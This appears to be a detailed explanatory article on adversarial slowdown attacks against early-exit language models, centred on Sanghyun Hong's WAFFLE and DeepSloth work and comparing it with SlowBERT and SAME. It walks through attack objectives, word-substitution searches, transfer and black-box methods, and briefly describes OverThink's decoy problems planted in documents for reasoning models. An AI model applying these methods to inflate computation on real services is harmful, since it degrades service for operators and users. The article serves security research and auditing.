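# Sanghyun Hong's work on adversarial slowdown of early-exit language models

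## How early exits save computation, and how Hong came to attack them

Early exit reduces the computation a neural network uses. An ordinary network passes every input through its whole stack of layers. An early-exit model, also known as a multi-exit model, has small extra classifiers on its intermediate layers. When an input looks easy, the model answers from one of these classifiers and skips the layers above it. An adversarial slowdown attack reduces that saving by altering an input so that the model uses more layers than it otherwise would.

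Sanghyun Hong, a researcher at Oregon State University, worked on early exits before he attacked them, first in image models and then in language models. Zachary Coalson, Gabriel Ritter, Rakesh Bobba and Hong, all of Oregon State, presented the attack on language models in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

BERT, the language model in the title, has twelve layers of equal size in its standard version. To make it sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer puts a classifier on top of the twelfth layer and trains the whole model on labelled examples. The model then uses as much computation on a clearly positive review as on an ironic one of the same length, although a classifier on the fourth layer might have labelled the clear one correctly. Adding classifiers to earlier layers takes little extra computation,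 since each can be a single linear layer, but it is harder to know when to trust them, because nobody has the correct label when the model is in use. The model therefore needs an exit rule, a test it applies after each layer to determine whether to stop there.

### Three exit rules

The simplest of the rules that Coalson and colleagues attacked comes from *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020). After each layer, an internal classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. The model computes the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. If the entropy is below a preset threshold, the model returns the answer and stops; otherwise it computes the next layer and repeats the test. A higher threshold makes the model faster but less accurate. Xin and colleagues saved up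 to about 40% of running time with little loss of quality.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, objected that a single classifier's probabilities are a poor guide, because networks often give high probability to a wrong label. Their rule, PABEE (patience-based early exit), uses only the top label at each layer. A counter starts at zero, goes up by one when a layer's top label matches the previous layer's, and resets to zero when they differ. The model stops when the counter reaches a preset number, called the patience.

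Zhou and colleagues and Coalson and colleagues both used a patience of 6 in their main experiments, which means that seven classifiers in a row must give the same label before an input can exit early. An input therefore cannot leave a twelve-layer model before layer 7, so it can skip at most five layers. Zhou and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 1.57 times on ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights across its layers. If the label changes even once at layer 6 or 7, the input must go through all twelve layers, because the count of consecutive agreements cannot reach six before the last layer.

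PastFuture, from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Past-Future Early Exit Method for Accelerating Inference*, goes back to entropy but gives the classifier more to work with. At each layer the model does the following:

1. It combines the vectors that summarise the input at every layer so far into one "past" vector.
2. Small trained modules estimate, from the current layer's vector, what each of the remaining layers would have produced. The model combines these estimates into one "future" vector.
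3. A gate computes a weight between 0 and 1 from the past vector and mixes the two vectors in that proportion.
4. The classifier labels the mixture, and the model stops if the entropy is below the threshold.

If no layer passes the test, the model runs all its layers. The extra components improve accuracy at high speed. Liao and colleagues report an average benchmark score of 82.5 with BERT running at roughly twice its normal speed, compared with 80.0 for PABEE and 74.7 for DeeBERT.

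Zhou and colleagues also claimed that their method made models more robust, and subtitled their paper "Fast and Robust Inference with Early Exit". They tested robustness with TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until a model gives a wrong answer. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT's accuracy under attack was 9.8% without PABEE and 30.2% with it. They attribute the difference to the attacker having to fool several classifiers at once.

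The title of the 2023 paper is a reply to this claim, though the two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues counted correct answers and the number of queries the attacker needed, but not how many layers the model used on the altered texts. Requiring agreement between layers makes it harder to force a model into one particular wrong answer, but a slowdown attack only has to keep the layers from agreeing.

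### Efficacy, and the most an attack can cost

Coalson and colleagues measured slowdown using efficacy, a metric from Hong's earlier study of image models, *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020). Efficacy is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis is the computation spent, as a share of what the full model would use, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the share of test inputs that have finished by that point.

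That area has a plain meaning. An input that stops after a share c of the full computation contributes a step: zero up to c, one from there on. The area under the step is 1 − c. The curve for a whole test set is the average of such steps, so:

efficacy = 1 − (average share of full computation used)

Xin and colleagues had already defined the same quantity for models with equal layers, under the name "expected saving". The speed-up over the full model is then 1 / (1 − efficacy). An appendix to the 2023 paper describes speed-up as "the inverse of the efficacy", which is imprecise because the two formulas agree only at an efficacy of 0.50. The experimenters set the DeeBERT models in that paper to run 1.5 times faster than normal. Those models have efficacies of about 0.35, which fits the first formula, since 1 / 0.65 is about 1.5.

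A model with an efficacy of 0.50 uses half the full computation on an average input. If an attack lowers its efficacy to 0.05, as happened to PastFuture on MNLI in the 2023 experiments, the model uses 95% of the full computation. The attack has removed nine tenths of the saving, and an average input now takes 1.9 times as much computation. Both descriptions are correct, but the first sounds much worse. An attack can do less to a model that starts at 0.35, since even a perfect attack raises its computation only from 65% to 100% of the full amount, or about 1.5 times.

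Measured running times roughly match this calculation. On five tasks, DeeBERT took 21% to 38% longer to process the texts that Coalson and colleagues altered than the originals, close to the 22% to 40% predicted from the change in efficacy. Small differences in efficacy are less reliable, because Hong and colleagues estimate the area by joining measured points with straight lines. With twelve evenly spaced exits, this can overstate the saving by about 0.04, so an efficacy of 0.05 may mean almost no saving.

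By the same formula, an altered input can at worst make the model run every layer and every internal classifier, and the classifiers require little computation. PABEE adds fewer than 40,000 parameters to ALBERT's 12 million. PastFuture's estimating modules also add some work, but they process one vector per layer, whereas a full layer processes every word. So a fully successful attack makes the model use about as much computation as it would without exits.

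Whether this harms the owner depends on what they planned for. An owner who bought hardware for the average amount of computation, or promised a response time that assumes early exits, can be in trouble even when the model does no more computation than an ordinary model routinely would. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on running time, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also describe an attacker who takes away the savings. They add that under sustained load, the whole system's resource use can in some cases approach or exceed that of the model without exits.

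### From overthinking to DeepSloth

Hong's first paper on the subject presented early exits as a remedy for what it called overthinking. A network overthinks an input when one of its internal classifiers has already produced the correct label but the network keeps computing. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2019), by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, all then at the University of Maryland, tested this by attaching six internal classifiers to each of four image-recognition networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 95% of test images did not need the full depth of the network. The figure was 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

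Those shares assume a perfect way to tell when an answer is right. Kaya and colleagues also tested a practical rule, which stops once the top label's probability passes a threshold. It still cut average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, usually without losing accuracy. The added classifiers again added little computation, and the operation counts of the four networks did not change to one decimal place.

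The 2019 paper also reported a security benefit. The team tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the network output the attacker's chosen label whenever a small white square appears in the picture. Early exits raised its accuracy on such pictures from 12% to 84%, because the backdoor took effect mainly in the later layers.

Hong and Yiğitcan Kaya jointly led the next paper, presented at ICLR in 2021, on how an attacker could target the exits themselves. Its attack, DeepSloth, targets four image models on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Three are standard networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) with internal classifiers added by the 2019 method. The fourth, MSDNet, was designed with early exits and uses entropy instead of top probability to decide when to stop. The figures below come from the stricter of two settings, in which the experimenters chose exit thresholds that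 reduced each model's accuracy by at most 5% of its best.

Hong and colleagues first tried existing attacks, which change pixels imperceptibly to cause wrong answers, but these often made the models faster. One attack that targets the average error across all exits raised efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.85 for VGG-16 and from 0.52 to 0.82 for ResNet-56, while accuracy fell to 10% and 1%, respectively. The models sped up because such attacks push the classifiers to assign a high probability to a wrong label, and a high probability triggers an exit whether the label is right or wrong.

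DeepSloth uses the same procedure as those attacks but with a different objective. At each step, it adjusts the pixels to push every internal classifier towards giving all labels equal probability, which maximizes entropy and minimizes the top probability. WAFFLE, the word-substitution attack in the 2023 paper, similarly scores texts by how close the classifiers' outputs are to equal probabilities.

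The attack cut the efficacy of image models by 90% to 100%, to between 0.00 and 0.06. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.01, which means the model went from using 23% of the full computation to 99%, a 4.3-fold increase. Language models save less computation to begin with, so an attack can't increase their computation by nearly as large a multiple.

Accuracy usually collapsed as well, to 13% for VGG-16. But a variant of the attack that slightly favours the correct label left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02, so someone checking the model's answers could easily miss the attack.

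These results assume an attacker who knows the model completely and alters each image separately. Applying a single perturbation to all images was far less effective, lowering VGG-16's score only from 0.77 to 0.62. Images that the team prepared on an MSDNet slowed VGG-16 about as much (0.63), but images prepared on VGG-16 hardly slowed the MSDNet.

The attacker also has to run several forward and backward passes through the model to alter one image, which takes more computation than the victim wastes on it. Hong and colleagues concede that this might make the attack unattractive, and they looked for a setting where the victim loses something other than computation. They found one in models split between a small device and the cloud. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an input to the cloud only if it fails the exit test there. They estimate that a round trip to a nearby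 server takes about 11 milliseconds.

| MSDNet, divided at its first exit | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs sent to the cloud, normally | 5% | 67% |
| Average delay, normally | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Inputs sent to the cloud, under attack | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average delay, under attack | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

The abstract sums this up by saying that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×". In the body of the paper, this figure compares the delay added to the victim with the time the attacker spends. Preparing an image takes about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor and delays the victim by roughly 3.6 or 10.5 milliseconds. The abstract's wording suggests a comparison of the delay before and after the attack, but that delay grows about 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet and about 22 times on CIFAR-10, which is well outside the stated range. Gu and colleagues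 also interpret the figure as relating added delay to attacker time, and they commend the paper as a rare case that reports the attacker's effort.

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. Hong and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Training against ordinary attacks raised the model's efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to about 0.32, but lowered its efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and its accuracy on them from 89% to 72%.

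Training the exits on DeepSloth's images worked better against slowdown, with an efficacy of 0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under attack. The paper calls this protection limited, though the attacked model uses 56% of the full computation, compared with 99% for the undefended one. Accuracy on clean images was again 72%, a drop of seventeen points, which is large for a technique meant to save computation without hurting the answers. The model was also weaker against attacks that aim at wrong answers.

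These experiments all used images, but an appendix to the DeepSloth paper already cites a language model, PABEE, as an example of the computationally demanding models that engineers might divide between device and cloud.

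## How WAFFLE chooses which words to change

The attacker in the 2023 paper can change words in a text before the model processes it, and tries to make the text pass every early exit so that the model answers only at its last layer. Coalson and colleagues argue that this could raise the operator's costs or push response times outside the range guaranteed for a real-time system. Hong and colleagues had already compared slowdown to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads a service until others can't use it. The attacker can send altered texts to the model, as any user of a public system can. Some experiments assume the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and others assume only partial knowledge.

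The attacker does not need a wrong answer. A correct label from layer 12 counts as a success.

WAFFLE also tries to keep the altered text close to the original in meaning. This restriction makes sense for an attacker who tampers with other people's texts and wants to go unnoticed, or for a developer who wants to know how much ordinary-looking inputs could slow a model down. Someone who writes their own queries has little reason to care about it, since they could send whatever text slows the model most.

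### Why DeepSloth does not carry over to text

DeepSloth adjusts pixels in many small steps, never changing any pixel by more than 3% of the brightness scale. Coalson and colleagues list three obstacles to doing the same with words.

A gradient-based attack changes its input in small steps, and computing the direction of each step requires the model's parameters, which attackers on language models often don't have. Small steps are also hard to take in text because words are discrete. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a small step away from that vector usually lands where there is no word. Replacing the word with a real neighbour can be a much bigger change, with a large effect on the model's output.

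The remaining obstacle is the objective. DeepSloth measures the distance from equal probabilities with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Coalson and colleagues say that using it directly in a text attack leads to unlimited edits, until the text is completely different from the original, so they wanted a score between 0 and 1. Their argument is incomplete, because cross-entropy has a lower limit, which it reaches at equal probabilities, and a search could stop near it.

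A bounded score also keeps one very confident exit from dominating the search. On a two-label task, an exit that gives one label a probability of 99.99% contributes 4.6 to the cross-entropy, while an undecided exit contributes 0.7, so one very confident exit can outweigh several others. In WAFFLE's score, no exit can count for more than 1.

### The slowdown score

Coalson and colleagues define the score of an altered text as:

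s(x′, f) = Σ (i = 1 to K) [ 1 − L(F_i(x′), ŷ) / (N − 1) ]

- x′ is the altered text and f is the model under attack.
- K is the number of early exits, which is 11 in a twelve-layer model.
- N is the number of labels.
- F_i(x′) is the list of probabilities that the i-th internal classifier gives to the labels.
- ŷ is the list that gives every label the same probability, 1/N.
- L is the ℓ1 distance between the two lists: the difference for each label, without its sign, added up over all labels.

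Suppose a review can be positive or negative, and one exit gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.45, so the total distance is 0.9 and the exit scores 0.1. An exit that gives 0.55 and 0.45 has a distance of 0.1 and scores 0.9. WAFFLE searches for texts that move as many exits as possible from uneven probabilities like the first pair to nearly even ones like the second.

The paper states that the score lies between 0 and 1, but the formula adds up the scores of all the exits, so with 11 exits it can reach 11. It stays in that range only if the attack divides the sum by K, the number of exits. The constant 1/(N − 1) is also correct only for two labels. With three labels, a completely certain exit is at a distance of 4/3 from equal probabilities, so it scores 1/3 instead of 0. A constant of N/(2(N − 1)) would give 0 for any number of labels. Of the seven tasks in the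 experiments, only MNLI has three labels.

Neither problem changes which of two texts scores higher, but both matter because the search stops when the score reaches a threshold, α. On a three-label task, every text would meet a threshold of 0.3, even one on which all the exits were certain. Coalson and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1 and saw slowdown increase over most of that range, which suggests that their program averages the exits' scores rather than summing them. If it summed the scores of the 11 exits, a text would reach 1 with an average of only 0.09 per exit, and many unaltered texts probably score that much already.

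### Searching for replacements

WAFFLE puts this score into two existing attacks that were built to cause wrong answers. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one of them, TextFooler. The WAFFLE version works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn, measures how much the slowdown score rises, and ranks the words by that rise. It ignores very common words such as "the" and "when".
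2. For the highest-ranked word, it collects the nearest synonyms (50 in the original TextFooler) and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. It tries each synonym in the text. A separate model compares the new version with the version just before it, and the attack discards the synonym if the two are not similar enough.
4. It computes the slowdown score for the synonyms that remain. If any of them reaches α, the attack returns the version closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the highest-scoring synonym and moves on to the next word.

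TextFooler returns no text if it has tried every word and the label hasn't changed. WAFFLE returns its text even if it falls short of α, since the text may still slow the model down. Because step 3 compares each version only with the one before it, small shifts in meaning can add up over several replacements.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm contains an error. It replaces a word only if the current text scores higher than the lowest-scoring synonym, a condition left over from TextFooler, which looks for the lowest score. Followed literally, this condition would make WAFFLE skip a word whenever every synonym raised the score. Coalson and colleagues' explanation of the algorithm gives the rule described above.

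The search takes a lot of computation. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, Jin and colleagues' original attack queried BERT 166 times per text. The victim wastes less than one full run of its model each time it processes a text, so if WAFFLE needs a similar number of queries, preparing a text takes far more computation than the victim wastes in processing it once. An attacker could make up the difference only by sending the same text many times.

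*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced the other attack, A2T, which was designed to be faster. A2T uses gradients to rank all the words after one forward and one backward pass, while TextFooler needs a separate run for each deleted word. A2T also uses a smaller model to compare sentences. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. WAFFLE's version of A2T considers 20 synonyms per word, always takes the one with the highest slowdown score, and stops at α. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, the algorithm ranks words using gradients, but the accompanying text describes deleting words one by one.

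Sometimes replacing one word is enough to prevent an early exit. Coalson and colleagues take the sentence "He can not have been working" from CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The model labels it acceptable at an early exit. When WAFFLE changes "He" to "Her", the sentence goes through all 11 internal classifiers without exiting, and the last layer labels it unacceptable.

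The model's answer is correct, because "Her can not have been working" is not acceptable English. The paper calls it a misclassification because the original sentence was acceptable, but the replacement changed the right label. The accuracy figures on CoLA may therefore overstate how many mistakes the attack causes.

### Why a score based on confidence works against PABEE

DeeBERT and PastFuture exit when entropy is low, so pushing their classifiers towards equal probabilities keeps the models running. PABEE doesn't use confidence and only checks whether the top label stays the same from one layer to the next, so the score affects it indirectly. When a classifier gives two labels 51% and 49%, a slight difference at the next layer can put the other label on top, which resets the patience counter to zero.

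With a patience of 6, an input whose label changes at layer f can't exit before layer f + 6. A change at layer 2 therefore adds only one layer, while a change at layer 6 or later, if it comes before the exit, makes the input run through every layer.

Coalson and colleagues show one altered text for each of their seven tasks, all written to attack PABEE. PABEE exited at layer 7 on four of the original texts, at layer 8 on two and at layer 10 on one. It ran to layer 12 on all seven altered versions.

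If every classifier on a two-label task picked its label by an independent coin toss, fewer than 5% of inputs would exit before layer 12. Real classifiers agree more often because each layer builds on the output of the one below.

Outputs can also move towards equal probabilities without any label changing. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, used DeepSloth's objective in a word-substitution attack and found it weak against patience-based exits. With a patience of 5, the average exit layer of an ALBERT model on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, rose only from 7.1 to 7.3. Their own attack, SlowBERT, raised it to 11.2. SlowBERT ranks texts first by exit layer and breaks ties by closeness to equal probabilities.

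They explain the weakness with invented outputs for a film review, where "positive" is always the top label. WAFFLE's score, averaged over the three exits, has the same problem:

| Version | Probability of "positive" at exits 1, 2 and 3 | WAFFLE's average score | Exit with a confidence threshold of 0.8 | Exit with a patience of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55, 0.65, 0.91 | 0.59 | 3 | 3 |
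| Edit A | 0.55, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Edit B | 0.53, 0.60, 0.81 | 0.71 | 3 | 3 |

Edit A scores higher than the original but makes the threshold-based model exit earlier, because the second classifier is now confident enough to stop. Edit B brings all three exits closer to 0.5 without delaying either model.

WAFFLE still removed more than half of PABEE's saving on all seven tasks, so the problem can't be severe. The bounded score may be part of the reason, since it gives a single confident exit less influence on the search than cross-entropy does.

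*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) deals with patience more directly. Its attack, SAME, pushes each exit towards equal probabilities and also pushes neighbouring exits to predict different labels. It gives each exit a target label. If an exit's most likely label matches the previous exit's target, SAME pushes that exit towards its second most likely label. Unlike WAFFLE, SAME is limited to changing 10% of the words.

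Unlike SlowBERT and SAME, WAFFLE does not check where each candidate text exits. This makes it less precise, but its search needs neither the exit rule nor the threshold.

### Who can run the attack

WAFFLE needs the output of every internal classifier, but an outside user normally sees only the final answer. A model that stops at layer 4 doesn't run the classifiers above it, so the attacker must be able to run the model with its exits switched off. Coalson and colleagues use the TextFooler version of WAFFLE to represent a black-box attack, meaning one without access to the model's internals. The original TextFooler fits that description because it needs only the model's predictions and their confidence scores. WAFFLE's version doesn't use gradients, but it still requires access to the model's internals.

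Zhang and colleagues found a way around this for SlowBERT, which needs only the exit layer and the final output. They sent the model many texts, grouped the response times into clusters, and treated each cluster as one exit. This let them infer the exit layer with more than 85% accuracy, even for late exits, where response times vary more. WAFFLE can't use this method because it needs the probabilities at each exit, which response times don't reveal. An outsider using WAFFLE would have to prepare the texts on a surrogate model that they train themselves and can inspect.

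Coalson and colleagues present WAFFLE mainly as a tool for developers, who have all the access it requires to their own models. They released the code and built the attack into TextAttack, an open-source framework for testing language models. They invite users to "audit the vulnerability" of early-exit models, and a setting in the scripts switches between the original attacks and the slowdown versions. They acknowledge that someone could use the release to disrupt real systems, but they expect practitioners to adopt it widely and test their systems before making them public.

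WAFFLE needs access to the model's internals, which makes it more useful to a developer than to an outsider. A developer whose model does well against WAFFLE should still be careful. WAFFLE tries one word at a time and never revisits earlier choices, so it can miss combinations of words that would slow the model down more.

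## Which exit rules lost the most, and how much an attacker must know

Coalson and colleagues ran WAFFLE on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for English. The models must judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP). DeeBERT ran on BERT, and PABEE and PastFuture ran on ALBERT. The team set PastFuture to run twice as fast as the full model and DeeBERT to run 1.5 times as fast.

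They report 17 of the 21 possible pairs of exit rule and task, leaving out DeeBERT on MNLI and SST-2 and PastFuture on SST-2 and CoLA. These are three of the larger losses, all from the TextFooler version of WAFFLE:

| Exit rule and task | Efficacy before and after | Computation, relative to original texts | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PastFuture, MNLI | 0.50 → 0.05 | 1.9 times | 86% → 45% |
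| PABEE, QNLI | 0.31 → 0.06 | 1.4 times | 91% → 51% |
| DeeBERT, MRPC | 0.35 → 0.09 | 1.4 times | 82% → 61% |

This version removed an average of 70% of the saving across all 17 pairs. QQP lost the least under every exit rule. The A2T version removed only about a third of the saving.

Coalson and colleagues also ran the original TextFooler and A2T attacks, which are designed to cause wrong answers, and call them ineffective at causing slowdown. That is true for DeeBERT, where TextFooler removed about a tenth of the saving on average and made the model faster on QQP. But TextFooler removed 30% of PABEE's saving and 42% of PastFuture's. On QNLI it cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19, while WAFFLE's A2T version reduced it only to 0.33. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can therefore slow some of these models substantially without trying to.

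WAFFLE also lowered accuracy, by an average of 18 percentage points on DeeBERT, 36 on PABEE and 34 on PastFuture. On several two-label tasks, PABEE's accuracy fell close to 50%, roughly what guessing would give. Plain TextFooler lowered PABEE's accuracy more, to 22% on SST-2 and 5% on CoLA.

The team varied α, the slowdown score at which the search stops, only on QNLI. Raising it made all three models slower and less accurate, but with diminishing returns. PastFuture's efficacy fell much more slowly once α passed 0.4 and stopped falling at 0.8, where accuracy began to rise again. An attacker can get most of the effect from a moderate setting and avoid the much longer search that higher values require.

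The paper gives running times only for DeeBERT. They rose least on QQP (21%) and most on MRPC (38%), which are modest delays given that the attack removed 39% and 74% of the saving on those two tasks. Nobody timed PastFuture, but its running time should have risen more, since its computation grew 1.6 to 1.9 times.

### Are more complex exit rules more vulnerable?

Coalson and colleagues conclude from these results that "the more complex a mechanism is, the more vulnerable it is", and rank PastFuture as the most vulnerable, then PABEE, then DeeBERT. Their figures support this only if vulnerability means the absolute drop in efficacy, and even then only for PastFuture. The top half of this table averages the four tasks on which they tested all three rules (RTE, MRPC, QNLI and QQP):

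| | DeeBERT | PABEE | PastFuture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment, four tasks** | | | |
| Efficacy before | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Efficacy after | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Drop in efficacy | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Share of saving lost | 63% | 68% | 69% |
| **All three rules on BERT** | | | |
| RTE | 0.32 → 0.11 (66% lost) | 0.22 → 0.08 (64%) | 0.47 → 0.11 (77%) |
| QQP | 0.32 → 0.18 (44% lost) | 0.35 → 0.16 (54%) | 0.50 → 0.26 (48%) |

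PastFuture lost the most computational savings because the experimenters had set it to run faster, so it had more savings to begin with. All three rules lost nearly the same share of their original savings, and PastFuture still saved slightly more computation under attack than the other two.

Coalson and colleagues' explanation for PABEE's rank doesn't fit their results either. They write that PastFuture and PABEE allow more aggressive savings than DeeBERT, which an attacker can exploit, but in their experiment PABEE saved less computation than DeeBERT before the attack.

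In the main experiment, DeeBERT also ran on a different base model from the others, so the effect of the exit rule can't be separated from that of the base model. The appendix offers a fairer comparison, in which the team attacked BERT models with each of the three exit rules to test whether altered texts also work on other models. The bottom half of the table gives those results. PastFuture lost the largest share on RTE, and PABEE lost the largest on QQP. Two tasks with one model each aren't enough to rank the rules, especially as two DeeBERT models that differed only in their training seed started at 0.32 and 0.36 on RTE.

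Two other groups compared a confidence-based rule with a patience-based one, and neither found that patience made a model more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues used SAME to attack DeeBERT (confidence-based) and PABEE (patience-based) on the same BERT model. The word-substitution version removed 90% of DeeBERT's gain in speed and 86% of PABEE's, and they judged the two "equally vulnerable". The base model made more difference than the exit rule. On SST-2, SAME cut DeeBERT's speed-up from 2.40 to 1.10 on BERT, but only from 2.31 to 1.63 on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained for longer on more text.

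Zhang and colleagues tested several thresholds for each rule, so we can compare models that save about the same amount before the attack. Their confidence rule stops when the top probability is high enough, which is equivalent to DeeBERT's entropy test on two-label tasks. On MRPC, two BERT models with efficacies of 0.49 (confidence) and 0.46 (patience) both lost 81% of their saving to SlowBERT. With ALBERT, the confidence model lost 86% and the patience model lost 76%.

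Coalson and colleagues also say that methods with more aggressive savings are more vulnerable. This version of their finding is better supported, at least for the absolute amount of computation at stake. The complexity of the exit rule explains little once the comparison accounts for the starting point and the base model.

### Attacks with less knowledge of the model

An outsider, who can't read the victim's internal classifiers, has to hope that texts prepared on a surrogate model also slow the victim. Coalson and colleagues tested this on RTE and QQP with surrogates that differed from the victim in one respect at a time:

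| How the surrogate differs from the victim | Average share of the victim's saving removed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (direct attack, all on BERT) | 59% |
| Training seed | 33% |
| Exit rule | 21% |
| Base model (BERT or ALBERT, both with PABEE) | 6% |

The main text makes transfer between exit rules look stronger than it is overall, because it shows only the strongest of six combinations. On RTE, texts prepared on PABEE cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.29, while texts prepared on DeeBERT cut it only to 0.40.

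The main text understates transfer between base models because it reports only RTE and QQP, where the transferred texts did almost nothing. The appendix covers all seven tasks. On MNLI, texts prepared on BERT lowered ALBERT's efficacy from 0.28 to 0.16. On SST-2, texts prepared on ALBERT lowered BERT's from 0.32 to 0.21. Averaged over all the tasks, the transferred texts removed about a fifth of the saving, similar to the loss from transfer between exit rules on RTE and QQP. Coalson and colleagues conclude that knowing the victim's base model matters more than knowing its exit rule, but they tested transfer between exit rules only on those two tasks.

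Some of the transferred slowdown may have little to do with WAFFLE's objective, because plain TextFooler, attacking ALBERT directly, also lowered PABEE's efficacy on MNLI to 0.17. The team reports no test with random synonym swaps, which would show how much of the slowdown comes from simply changing the text.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, sharing a base model helped altered texts transfer more than sharing an exit rule did, although they write that texts transfer better between models with the same exit rule and mention the base model second. When DeeBERT on BERT was the victim, texts from a surrogate with the same base model and a different rule removed 45% of the gain in speed on average, compared with 30% for a surrogate with the same rule on RoBERTa. With PABEE on BERT as the victim, the averages were 33% for the same base model and 25% for the same rule on ALBERT. Both studies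 therefore suggest that an attacker should match the base model first. That may be easy, because developers often build on a few public models.

An attacker without a surrogate could look for a trigger, a word that slows the model when added to any text. Coalson and colleagues drew 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary, put each one in front of a tenth of the SST-2 test sentences, and kept the word that caused the most slowdown, "unable". On the whole test set, it reduced efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%. Three copies in a row reduced efficacy by 18% but accuracy by only 3%. The paper doesn't name the exit rule used in this test. If these are relative reductions and efficacy started at 0.37, as it did for PABEE on SST-2, three copies would add about a tenth to the model's computation. The effect is small, but the attacker can reuse the word without searching again.

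An outsider can achieve much more with SlowBERT, because it estimates the exit layer from the response time and needs no surrogate. Zhang and colleagues tested it with and without access to the model's internals and found little difference. On SST-2, an ALBERT model with a patience of 5 normally stopped after an average of 6.4 layers. The attack raised this to 10.9 layers with full access and to 10.5 without it, using about 66 queries per text. The attacker still needs the probabilities behind the final answer and response times consistent enough to distinguish adjacent layers. The published tests ran on the researchers' own server, without the network delays and competing traffic of a public service.

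### How WAFFLE compares with SlowBERT and SAME

The figures reported for the three attacks, all from 2023, are hard to compare because each team measured something different. Zhang and colleagues report that SlowBERT increased a model's computation by up to 4.57 times. Their results for ALBERT on SST-2 include increases of that size. One confidence-based model there normally stopped after 1.9 of its 12 layers and needed 9.0 under attack. The multiple is large because the model was so fast to start with, and it still kept about a third of its saving from early exit. With a patience of 7, the same base model went from 8.3 layers to 11.5, an increase of only 1.4 times, but lost 77% of its saving.

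Chen and colleagues report that SAME removed 80% of the efficiency gain on average, compared with WAFFLE's 70%. They measure the gain as an increase in speed, which gives higher percentages than efficacy does. For example, when a speed-up falls from 2.40 to 1.10, the model loses 93% of its gain in speed but 84% of its saving in computation. Measured by speed, WAFFLE's average is about 78%, almost the same as SAME's.

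SAME achieved this with fewer changes. When its limit on altered words was cut from 10% to 3%, it still removed about 70% of the gain on BERT. A version that introduces misspellings and look-alike characters worked about as well as word substitution on DeeBERT (88%) but less well on PABEE (78%). On 24-layer models, SAME removed 89% of the gain, so extra depth offered little protection. Gu and colleagues credit SAME with slowdowns of up to 5 times, but the largest in its main results is about 2.6 times.

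All three teams claim to be first. Chen and colleagues posted SAME in May 2023, and both it and SlowBERT appeared at the language-processing conference ACL that July. WAFFLE, published at NeurIPS in December, cites neither and says that no prior work had studied slowdown in multi-exit language models. That was wrong by the time it was published, but NeurIPS submissions were due in May, so the Oregon State team probably did its work independently. Of the three papers, only WAFFLE tested PastFuture or looked for trigger words.

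### Attacks on models that generate text

Attacks on generative models can add far more computation than attacks on early exits, which can at most restore the full model's computation. A generative model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker can add computation by making the answer longer. Gu and colleagues describe NMTSloth, an attack on machine translation that changes a single character or token to delay the end of the output. It increased processing time on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153%. OverThink, an attack on reasoning models, plants decoy problems in web pages or documents that the model will read. Models under this attack produced up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still gave correct answers.

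Gu and colleagues warn against comparing such factors directly, because the studies measure different things against different baselines. Many of these attacks keep the model writing until it reaches the maximum length its operator has set, so the reported factor depends heavily on that limit. Of 1,455 public translation models that the NMTSloth team examined, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. An operator can lower the limit, but a low limit also cuts off legitimate long answers. In an early-exit attack, the model's depth limits the slowdown without any action from the operator.

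Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could both prevent a generative model from exiting early and make it write more. If each token took twice the computation and the answer had ten times as many tokens, total computation would rise about twentyfold. WAFFLE, SAME and SlowBERT all target classifiers, and there seems to be no published test of such an attack on a generative model with early exits.

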